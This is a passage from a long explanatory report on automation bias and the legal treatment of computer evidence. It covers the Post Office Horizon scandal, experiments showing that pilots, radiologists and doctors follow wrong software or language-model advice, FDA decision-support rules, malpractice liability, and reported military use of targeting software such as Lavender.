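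The Ministry of Justice has cautioned that new rules of evidence would not deal with a prosecutor who deliberately withholds information (Legal Cheek, *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, 2025). This is true, but section 69 could still have helped, because somebody would have had to tell the court that Horizon was operating properly. An engineer who knew about the bugs might well have refused to give that assurance. If the Post Office had used a manager who knew nothing about the software instead, his assurance would have been worth as little as the sheriff's unexplained complaint in *Whiteley*.

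### How the convictions fell

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The two sides settled after the trial, a few days before the High Court gave its main ruling on the Horizon software in December 2019, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019). Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon contained bugs, errors and defects that could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, as Wikiwand's *Bates & Others v Post Office Ltd* summarises. An appendix, the High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists them with the years in which they occurred.

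Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop the subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame. A subpostmaster on trial had been expected to produce alone the kind of evidence that 555 people later obtained only through a long and very expensive lawsuit.

The Court of Appeal quashed some convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act to overturn the rest. Solicitors Journal calls the Act unprecedented. Normally, a court examines each appeal and decides whether the conviction is safe. An Act that overturns hundreds of convictions together may also clear a few people who did steal. It was reasonable to accept this risk to clear the others quickly, especially as many had already waited decades, but courts might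 have avoided it by testing the records before they convicted anyone.

Sources disagree about how many people were wrongly convicted. Solicitors Journal counts more than 700 wrongful convictions. The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. Some of the difference may come from cases the Post Office did not prosecute itself. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support and had not finished reviewing those cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

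Seema Misra was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison on her son's tenth birthday. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them, and at least 59 others had contemplated suicide. He made 19 recommendations, including government-funded legal advice for people claiming compensation for shortfalls (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation*, 2025).

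Most of the people harmed were never convicted. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, at least ten times the number of people convicted, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. A subpostmaster who covered a false shortfall with her own savings never had the chance to ask a judge whether the software was right.

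The inquiry has not yet published its account of who knew what about Horizon. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote that five more volumes were some months away and that he would publish them together. He must first give the people and organisations he intends to criticise a chance to respond. The police are waiting for the final report before they recommend charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

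### Whether every computer needs proof

Ministers in two governments defended the presumption on practical grounds. Viscount Camrose said in April 2024 that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so a change could impede prosecutors. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch made much the same argument for the next government that December, warning of unnecessary delays.

Their argument was reasonable. An ordinary burglary trial might involve phone records, a shop's security video, a card payment and a doorbell camera's timestamp. If prosecutors had to call an engineer to vouch for each, the trial would take far longer and cost more, usually to establish something nobody disputes. A defendant with no real answer to the evidence could also use the requirement to delay his trial.

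Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, replied that if computer evidence is everywhere, courts have all the more reason to test it. She described the prosecution of nurses at the Princess of Wales Hospital who were accused of falsifying patient records that did not match computer data. The trial collapsed three years later, when it emerged that an engineer who came to fix a bug had removed the data that the nurses were accused of failing to collect. One of the nurses killed herself. The main evidence of wrongdoing in the case was a computer record that might have seemed routine.

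Both arguments are persuasive because they concern different kinds of evidence. A wrong time on a doorbell camera may not matter much if three witnesses saw the burglar. In the Post Office cases, however, a shortfall in the accounts was often the only evidence that a crime had happened. The party relying on a computer should therefore have to prove more when the case depends on the computer's output and the accused says it is wrong.

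### The proposals of 2026

Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and lawyer, proposed an amendment in February 2026 to bring back section 69. She withdrew it and in March proposed a more flexible one, which would abolish the presumption without requiring proof for every device.

| Rule | What the party using the record must show | What the accused must do |
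|---|---|---|
| Section 69 (until 2000) | That the computer worked properly, or that faults did not affect the record | Nothing at first |
| Current presumption | Nothing at first | Produce evidence of a fault |
| March 2026 proposal | Enough to satisfy the court reasonably that the evidence is reliable, if there is a reasonable challenge | Challenge the evidence |

The March proposal answers most of the practical objection, since nobody would need to call an engineer about an undisputed phone record. But it would also admit evidence that the court thinks "cannot reasonably" be challenged, and a judge in 2005 might have thought that about Horizon. If a subpostmaster had to identify a particular bug before the court would treat her challenge as reasonable, she would be no better off than under the presumption. She should only have to give a plausible account that conflicts with the record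 and show that the case depends on that record. The Post Office would then have to produce Fujitsu's fault records.

Other countries have stricter requirements for digital evidence than England and Wales. Lord Arbuthnot, citing a letter from the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, told the Lords that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India requires authentication through a strict statutory process. He added that criminal justice in these countries had not stopped functioning.

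Conservative and Liberal Democrat spokespeople also supported ending the presumption. According to Hansard, Lord Keen, for the Conservatives, complained that the government had had long enough to consider the issue, since its call for evidence had closed on 15 April 2025. Chakrabarti nevertheless withdrew her second amendment too. Hansard also records that Arbuthnot had left a meeting with Levitt believing she was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, rather than legislation.

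The government does not appear to have announced a replacement for the presumption since then. New procedural rules could probably make prosecutors hand over fault records earlier and explain how a system works. It is less clear that they could abolish a presumption that judges created, and Chakrabarti argued in February that this needed an Act. If the presumption survives, a defendant might get more documents but would still have to use them to find the fault.

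### What this would mean for an AI output

Section 69 would do little to guard against AI errors, because it required evidence that the computer was "operating properly". A facial recognition program that returns an innocent lookalike may be operating as its makers intended. A program that estimates likelihoods will sometimes be wrong even when it has no fault, whereas Horizon's duplicated deposit was a fault that an engineer could trace and correct.

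Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, told the Ministry of Justice that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for this reason. Their submission mentions biometric systems that identify suspects, programs that write witness statements and crime reports, and tools that predict risk.

The March proposal would work better because its test is whether the evidence is reliable. But a court would need to decide what the evidence must be reliable for, since a match good enough to serve as an investigative lead may fall far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. A prosecutor relying on a disputed match should have to show how often the program is right with images of similar quality, which version and threshold the police used, and what faults the supplier knew about. The prosecutor would still need corroboration, as police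 do before an arrest.

A supplier could produce these figures by testing each version of a program once, with independent experts checking the results. Because many police forces use the same programs, prosecutors could use those results in hundreds of trials. But the supplier would have to repeat the tests after any update that could change the results.

Some suppliers will refuse to explain their programs. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that information about an AI system's design and training may be commercially sensitive and unavailable even to the prosecutors who use the system. Under the presumption, this secrecy helps the prosecution, because the accused has to find the fault. The March proposal would let a court exclude evidence that had been reasonably challenged if the prosecution could not show it was reliable. Suppliers would then have a reason to cooperate, since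 police are unlikely to keep buying a program whose results they can't use at trial.

A defendant also can't challenge software evidence as such without knowing that software produced it, and he may not know if police describe a match as an ordinary identification. In July 2026 the Home Office announced reforms that could make it harder for defendants to find evidence of other kinds of mistake. Police in England and Wales must search the material they have collected for anything that might help the defence, and an average fraud case has more than 4 million documents. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* says that officers will be able to use AI to identify, sort and summarise this material.

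With so many documents, software may well find helpful evidence that a tired officer would miss. But Mondaq warns that a document can help the defence without containing the expected words. A Fujitsu engineer's note about a deposit the system had recorded twice might not mention theft, a shortfall or the subpostmaster on trial. If a program marked the note as irrelevant and nobody checked, her lawyer would not know to ask for it. Prosecutors could reduce this risk by telling the defence what they had instructed the program to look for, and by having a person read a random sample of the rejected documents.

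## Medical image readings and experiments on automation bias

Rules for facial recognition, passenger screening and school gun detectors call for people to check what the software reports. Real cases rarely show how often people do this, because usually nobody knows at the time which reports are wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong reports and count how many of them people catch. Psychologists were doing this in flight simulators by the 1990s, and researchers have since tried it with doctors who get a program's assessment of a scan or a diagnosis.

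### Two kinds of error in a flight simulator

In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong flag although other information contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it. The wrongful arrests in Jacksonville and Reno were errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to notice. If a bank employee never looks at a transaction because the software didn't flag it, she will probably never learn what she missed.

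In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Eighty students in a basic flight simulator used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed certain points on a map or a gauge moved into a red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that indicated when to press a button. The researchers told these students that the gauges and the map were always right but that the aid was not completely reliable.

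In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, each student faced 100 events. The automated aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although they could have seen the mistakes just by looking at the gauges or the map.

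The students followed the aid when it was wrong even though they underestimated its reliability. On average they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that it had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked properly, and about six fewer on the other 12. At those rates, an aid helps overall if it is right more than four times as often as it is wrong. That assumes people would trust a worse aid just as much, which they might not.

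Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco and a warning display falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators that would show whether there was a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. The Reno officer likewise testified that a face match needs corroboration and that he had none.

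Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that were not there. This is a problem for any system that relies on reviewers to record their own checks, because an officer who writes that he compared two faces and noticed the same scar might sincerely believe it even if there was no scar.

### Orders to verify

Skitka's NASA report also describes an experiment on remedies, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and a second group that they had to. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the students, the screen also added the word "Verify" to every instruction.

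The order to check, the word on the screen and the second person each made no measurable difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among those who had only heard that they could check. But the two groups missed the same number of unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the experiment in an aviation psychology journal.

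The difference makes sense, because an instruction from the aid prompts people to check, while nothing prompts them when it stays silent. To catch what the aid failed to announce, a student had to watch the gauges all the time, as if she had no aid. A police policy that tells officers to verify every alert has the same gap, because it doesn't help them find a wanted man whom the camera failed to recognise. An officer who used to study faces in the crowd may also stop doing so.

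The order to check may have helped a little. Students who had to verify followed 3.3 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.8 for the others, and a larger experiment might have shown that this small benefit was real. The second person in each pair also had multiplication problems to work through, so no pair included someone whose only job was checking. Still, an order to verify is often the main safeguard in police and company rules, and people in this experiment broke it about half the time, even though they had nothing to gain from doing so.

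Mosier and colleagues found that imposing accountability on pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, in which case an employer could not increase checking by demanding accountability.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

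In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether specialist training protects people from automation bias. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard description of what the radiologist sees that helps determine what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

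| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had been practising for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which published the study. They resisted wrong suggestions far better than their juniors but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with one. Inexperienced radiologists also moved further than their more experienced colleagues towards a suggested category that was too high. In a clinic, a category that is too high could lead to an unnecessary biopsy, while one that is too low could leave a cancer untreated.

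Anyone who copied every suggestion for the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. Based on the averages above, the inexperienced radiologists would have got about 62% of the 40 right, and the very experienced about 71%. So the inexperienced group would have done better by copying, because they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct suggestions than they gained by correcting wrong ones.

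These percentages may not apply to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system did not exist and that the researchers chose its error rate. A real program might be wrong much less often, and its mistakes would probably be on difficult mammograms that also confuse radiologists. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the same people would have done with no suggestion.

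A smaller experiment on brain scans did make that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in a blood vessel) in 20 scans, with and without AI. The AI had wrongly marked normal vessels in some scans. Inexperienced readers called those scans normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19.

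Experience probably helps because experts have already formed an opinion before they consider the software's output. This is awkward for employers, who may want software to make up for a lack of experts, because the junior doctors and newly trained officers who would gain most from correct flags are also the least able to reject wrong ones.

### Doctors who consult language models

A mammography program gives a doctor a category or marks a spot on an image. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, also gives reasons, which might help the doctor notice a mistake or persuade her to accept it.

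*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the six patients. Examiners marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

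Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Since only three of the six recommendations contained errors, the loss on those three patients was presumably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger.

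The trial has two limits. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem, but not whether the training reduced it. The comparison group also received correct advice rather than no advice, so some doctors in the other group may have scored lower because they lacked correct advice, not because the errors misled them.

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, addressed the second limit by including a group that saw no explanations. In their randomised trial of 111 medical students, misleading AI explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanations.

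Skin specialists gained much more from a language model in an experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Their program, CORA, searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to the passages it finds. Each of 46 doctors answered 16 questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and sources and could revise their own answers. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones, and only one doctor did worse with CORA than alone.

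When the doctors were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer about 65% of the time. They did so in 23 of 25 cases where they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, but in only eight of 23 where they thought at least one did.

It was reasonable for the doctors to give weight to the sources CORA cited. CORA was right on 93% of questions where most of the doctors who rated them saw support for its answer, and on 66% of the others. When a doctor saw support, following CORA corrected 93 wrong answers and made 15 right ones wrong. The study can't show that the citations made the doctors change their minds, because it didn't assign support at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support in the passages.

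These doctors read the evidence and judged it before deciding, as the rules require. But CORA had picked the evidence to fit its answer, much as facial recognition software picks a suspect who resembles the offender before a witness sees him. A textbook passage can be accurate and still describe a disease the patient does not have. Reading it is verification, but a doctor who wants corroboration would have to look for evidence CORA did not choose, such as another test or a guideline she found herself.

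### Warnings and traffic lights

As a simple safeguard, chatbots often carry a warning that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) report in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* that this warning didn't work in a randomised trial in medical education. The flight simulator experiment would lead one to expect this, since students there followed the aid's errors even though they underestimated its reliability. A general warning applies equally to every answer, so it gives the reader no reason to doubt the particular one she is reading.

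A more specific warning did better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six patients, again with serious errors in ChatGPT's recommendations for three of them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on the average of scores from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true benefit could plausibly be between about one and 14 points.

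The trial does not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the lights, but the lights probably had the larger effect, because only they distinguished good recommendations from bad ones. If so, the doctors may have relied on three other programs instead of the first. That helps as long as the three do not share the first one's mistakes. The researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than ones ChatGPT makes by itself, since models trained on similar text may go wrong on the same patients. A hospital should test such lights on real errors before depending on them.

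The course that taught students about automation bias is the closest match in these experiments to the AI Act's requirement that overseers remain aware of it. The course cut errors of commission by about a third but did not change errors of omission. That is a worthwhile gain from a short lesson, but a supplier or employer who does nothing more will leave most of the problem in place.

### Civil servants and police officers

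In some experiments, people followed an algorithm's advice no more readily than a human expert's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc reported three such experiments together in 2023, the first two with members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants saw a prediction about how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

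This result is compatible with Skitka's because the two studies made different comparisons. Skitka compared people with and without an aid, and found that the aid introduced new errors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from software with the same advice from a person. People may defer to wrong advice from either source, in which case a police force would gain little by replacing the software with an equally unreliable human adviser. Their participants also considered a written case with the contrary evidence in front of them, whereas Skitka's students had to keep looking for it while doing something else, so automation bias may result more from divided attention than from respect for computers.

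In the second experiment, people did defer selectively. They were more willing to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

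*‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock crime prediction system, supports the same conclusion. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. Such officers would be a useful check on a program that sent them somewhere absurd, but much less useful when the program's error matched their own mistaken hunch. A detective who already suspects a man will probably examine a match with that man's photograph less critically than a match with a stranger's, although the match is no more likely to be free of error.

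### Breast screening in Sweden

The experiments above tested whether people would catch planted errors. The Swedish MASAI trial instead tested whether patients do better or worse when radiologists rely on software in a planned way. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI.

Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* explains that in traditional screening two breast radiologists read every mammogram, and that there are not enough of these specialists. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It therefore affected how much human attention each mammogram got, although it could not decide that a woman was healthy.

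ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises the trial's earlier results. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and screening found 29% more cancers. Some cancers grow too slowly to ever harm the patient, so finding more is not a benefit in itself. The radiologists might also have become less careful with mammograms that the software rated as low risk, and missed dangerous cancers in them.

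In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 for every 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). The researchers concluded that AI-supported screening is non-inferior, meaning that it was not worse by more than a margin they had set.

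ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* goes further and says that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The arithmetic is right, but with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 interval cancers and 93. A difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that the AI group's screening detected a larger share of the cancers. The share in the other group was 73.8%, and epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the improvement was statistically significant. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detection did not come from raising more false alarms.

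As an invented example, suppose 1,000 mammograms include six cancers, and the software puts five of them among the 100 it rates riskiest. Two radiologists read those 100 and one reads the other 900. This takes 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45% fewer. The second radiologist now reads 100 mammograms with five cancers among them, instead of 1,000 with six. She is also likely to concentrate better when one mammogram in 20 shows cancer than when one in 167 does.

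The danger lies with the sixth cancer, because only one radiologist reads the scan instead of two, and she may assume that the software would have noticed anything serious. If she misses the cancer, that is an error of omission, and it will probably appear later as an interval cancer. The trial could therefore measure how patients fared with whatever automation bias the radiologists had, without needing to show that they had none. It found that this arrangement missed no more cancers than the old one, within the margin.

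This is a better reason to rely on software than a promise that a person will check everything, but it applies only to the division of work that the researchers tested. Epocrates takes the trial to mean that one radiologist with AI may be a viable alternative to two, although two radiologists still read the highest-risk mammograms in the AI group. A hospital that dropped the second reader altogether would be doing something the trial didn't test. To a lesser extent, the same is true of a hospital that bought a different program or screened a population in which cancer was more common.

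Police would find such a trial hard to copy. They could randomly assign cases to detectives with and without facial recognition and compare the arrests, but they might not learn which arrests were mistakes, since an innocent man who pleads guilty may never be counted as one. Doctors eventually learn the right answer unusually often, in part because a missed cancer grows until one of them finds it.

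### Software that a doctor can check

American law exempts some medical software from regulation because a doctor can check it. Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016. The Act excludes certain kinds of decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that lawyers call the excluded software "non-device". This software can reach doctors without the FDA's oversight.

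To qualify, software has to meet several conditions. One is that it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. Another is the independent-review test, which requires that the software be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, according to the statute as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy. The aim is to keep her from relying primarily on those recommendations when she decides about a patient.

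Suppose a program recommends an antibiotic and shows the laboratory result, the patient's allergies and the guideline that led to the recommendation, so a doctor can follow the reasoning and disagree with it. Another program shows only that the patient has an 80% risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor can do little except believe it or not. The first program is much closer to passing the test than the second.

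On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on how it applies these conditions, without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

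The most practical change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Previously, only software that offered a list of options could avoid regulation. Under the new guidance, the FDA will not enforce its requirements against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A sensible argument for this is that if a patient needs a particular drug, showing the doctor two worse ones does not make her decision safer. But she has to choose from a list, whereas she only has to agree with a single recommendation. None of the experiments above compared lists with single recommendations, so the effect of this change on automation bias is unknown.

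The FDA used to say that software for time-critical decisions failed the condition about supporting a professional's judgement. In the revised guidance, it says such software may fail the independent-review test instead, because the professional may not have time to review anything. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the practical result is the same and that the FDA has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical. The new position is still more logical, because a doctor with 30 seconds to act can't independently review even a clear explanation.

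The independent-review test depends on whether a doctor can check the software, but the experiments measured whether people actually checked. The students in Skitka's experiment could see perfectly reliable gauges and still followed most of the wrong instructions. CORA gave sources for its answers, and doctors were less likely to reject a wrong answer when they thought the sources supported it. Software could therefore pass the legal test and still mislead most of its users.

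Congress, not the FDA, wrote the test, and it does exclude software that no doctor could hope to check. The FDA also cannot watch every doctor at work, but it could ask a supplier for the kind of evidence that Dratsch and colleagues collected. The supplier would plant known errors among the software's recommendations, give the recommendations to doctors as experienced as its likely customers, and report how many errors they caught. If they caught only one in five, the FDA would have good reason to suspect that doctors would rely primarily on the software, whatever the supplier intended.

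### A doctor who overrides a flag

The independent-review test expects a doctor to reject a recommendation she thinks is wrong, but an American jury might hold the rejection against her if the recommendation was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist on trial for missing either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or an abnormality in a patient's chest. In the chest case, the delay in treatment led to the patient's death. Some participants read nothing about AI, and the rest read various accounts of what an AI program had found.

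Participants were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if an AI program had detected it, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. They blamed the radiologist less when they also learned how often the program was wrong. Bernstein, one of the researchers, warns in Brown University's account that a radiologist who misses something the AI found could be worse off than one who misses it without using AI.

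Jurors have some reason to react this way. A radiologist who dismisses a flag was warned, and it is fair to ask why she dismissed it. But suppose a program flags 100 mammograms, of which ten show cancer. A radiologist dismisses 86 of the flags, and one of those patients turns out to have cancer. She was right 85 times and spared 85 women further tests. The jury hears only about the missed cancer, and may think dismissing a flag is reckless unless somebody tells them that 90 of the 100 flags were false.

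A radiologist who expects this has a motive to accept flags she does not believe. Each accepted flag means at most another scan or a biopsy for the patient, who is unlikely to sue over it, while a dismissed one could end the radiologist's career. If many doctors reason this way, the software will in effect decide who has further tests, even though doctors sign every decision. A radiologist also has a motive to agree when the program finds nothing, because agreement may be the safest choice in court in either case. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable when she had agreed with the AI than when she had disagreed.

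The order in which a radiologist works may also affect the jury. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same researchers gave 282 people an invented malpractice case from their earlier work. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he had reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when he had reviewed it twice. His wrong conclusion and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions.

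It isn't irrational to judge the second radiologist more kindly, since negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and looking twice suggests more care than looking once. If he takes the first look before seeing the AI's answer, he also forms his own opinion, as CORA's doctors did. But a second look takes up time that hospitals hope to save by buying the software. The study measured how jurors react, so it doesn't show that a second look would catch more cancers.

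The participants read short descriptions, whereas a real trial has expert witnesses, opposing lawyers and jurors who argue with one another. The effect could be smaller there, or larger if a lawyer shows the scan on a screen with the AI's red circle still around the tumour. A hospital that wants its radiologists to reject wrong flags should keep a record of the program's error rate and of every override, with the reasons written down at the time, because a radiologist's lawyer would otherwise have little evidence to counter that image.

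## Military targets proposed by software

Armed forces increasingly use decision support systems, programs that combine intelligence from many sources and sometimes propose people or buildings to attack. Officially, a commander still approves every strike. A military analyst who wrongly accepts a proposal may cause many deaths, and outsiders seldom learn what he checked, whereas a radiologist who wrongly dismisses an automated flag may have to explain herself to a jury. The law of war already requires attackers to verify their targets, so the dispute is mostly about whether anyone does so when software proposes them.

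### Doing everything feasible

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect people in war. The rule requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, as Queguiner explains in a Red Cross journal article. Israel and the United States have not ratified the Protocol, but customary international law imposes much the same duty on them.

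"Feasible" generally means practicable in the circumstances, considering both military needs and the safety of civilians. Soldiers under fire may have time only for a quick check, whereas a headquarters choosing a building to attack weeks ahead can check much more. The legal test is based on the information reasonably available to planners at the time, not on what investigators discover later. This protects careful planners who turn out to be wrong, but not those who failed to open a file they could easily have obtained.

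In cases of doubt, Article 50 treats a person as a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is not helping the enemy's military action (official text reprinted in International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010).

Neither article gives a percentage, and lawyers disagree about how much doubt is enough. Suppose a program gives a man a score of 90, and nine in ten people with that score are fighters. A planner who knows nothing else about him has a reason for doubt, because one in ten people with that score is a civilian. No army waits for certainty, but Article 57 requires the planner to read the intelligence behind the score if he has time. The score may also measure only resemblance, like Jalil Richardson's "85 percent match" in Jacksonville, and not the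 probability that the man is a fighter.

### Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* described a program that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had reportedly used in Gaza to list suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The magazine worked with its sister publication, Local Call, and relied mainly on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program learned the characteristics of known militants and looked for those characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents.

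The IDF denied this, stating in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) that it used no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. The IDF's longer account (2024, updated October 2026) describes the checks its rules require.

| | Unnamed officers, in +972 Magazine | IDF |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | A program that scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | A database that cross-references existing intelligence |
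| Whom it lists | As many as 37,000 potential targets | Not a list of operatives whom the army may attack |
| Accuracy | About 90% in a sample | No figure, though it says staff verify the data |
| Human check | About 20 seconds, to make sure the target was male | Independent examination by an analyst and approval by an intelligence officer |
| Harm to civilians | A standing allowance of 15 or 20 deaths for each junior militant | A separate assessment for each strike |

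According to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. After finding that about 90% of them were affiliated with Hamas, the army approved the system for general use about two weeks into the war. If this is true, the army measured the system's positive predictive value, which many police forces never do.

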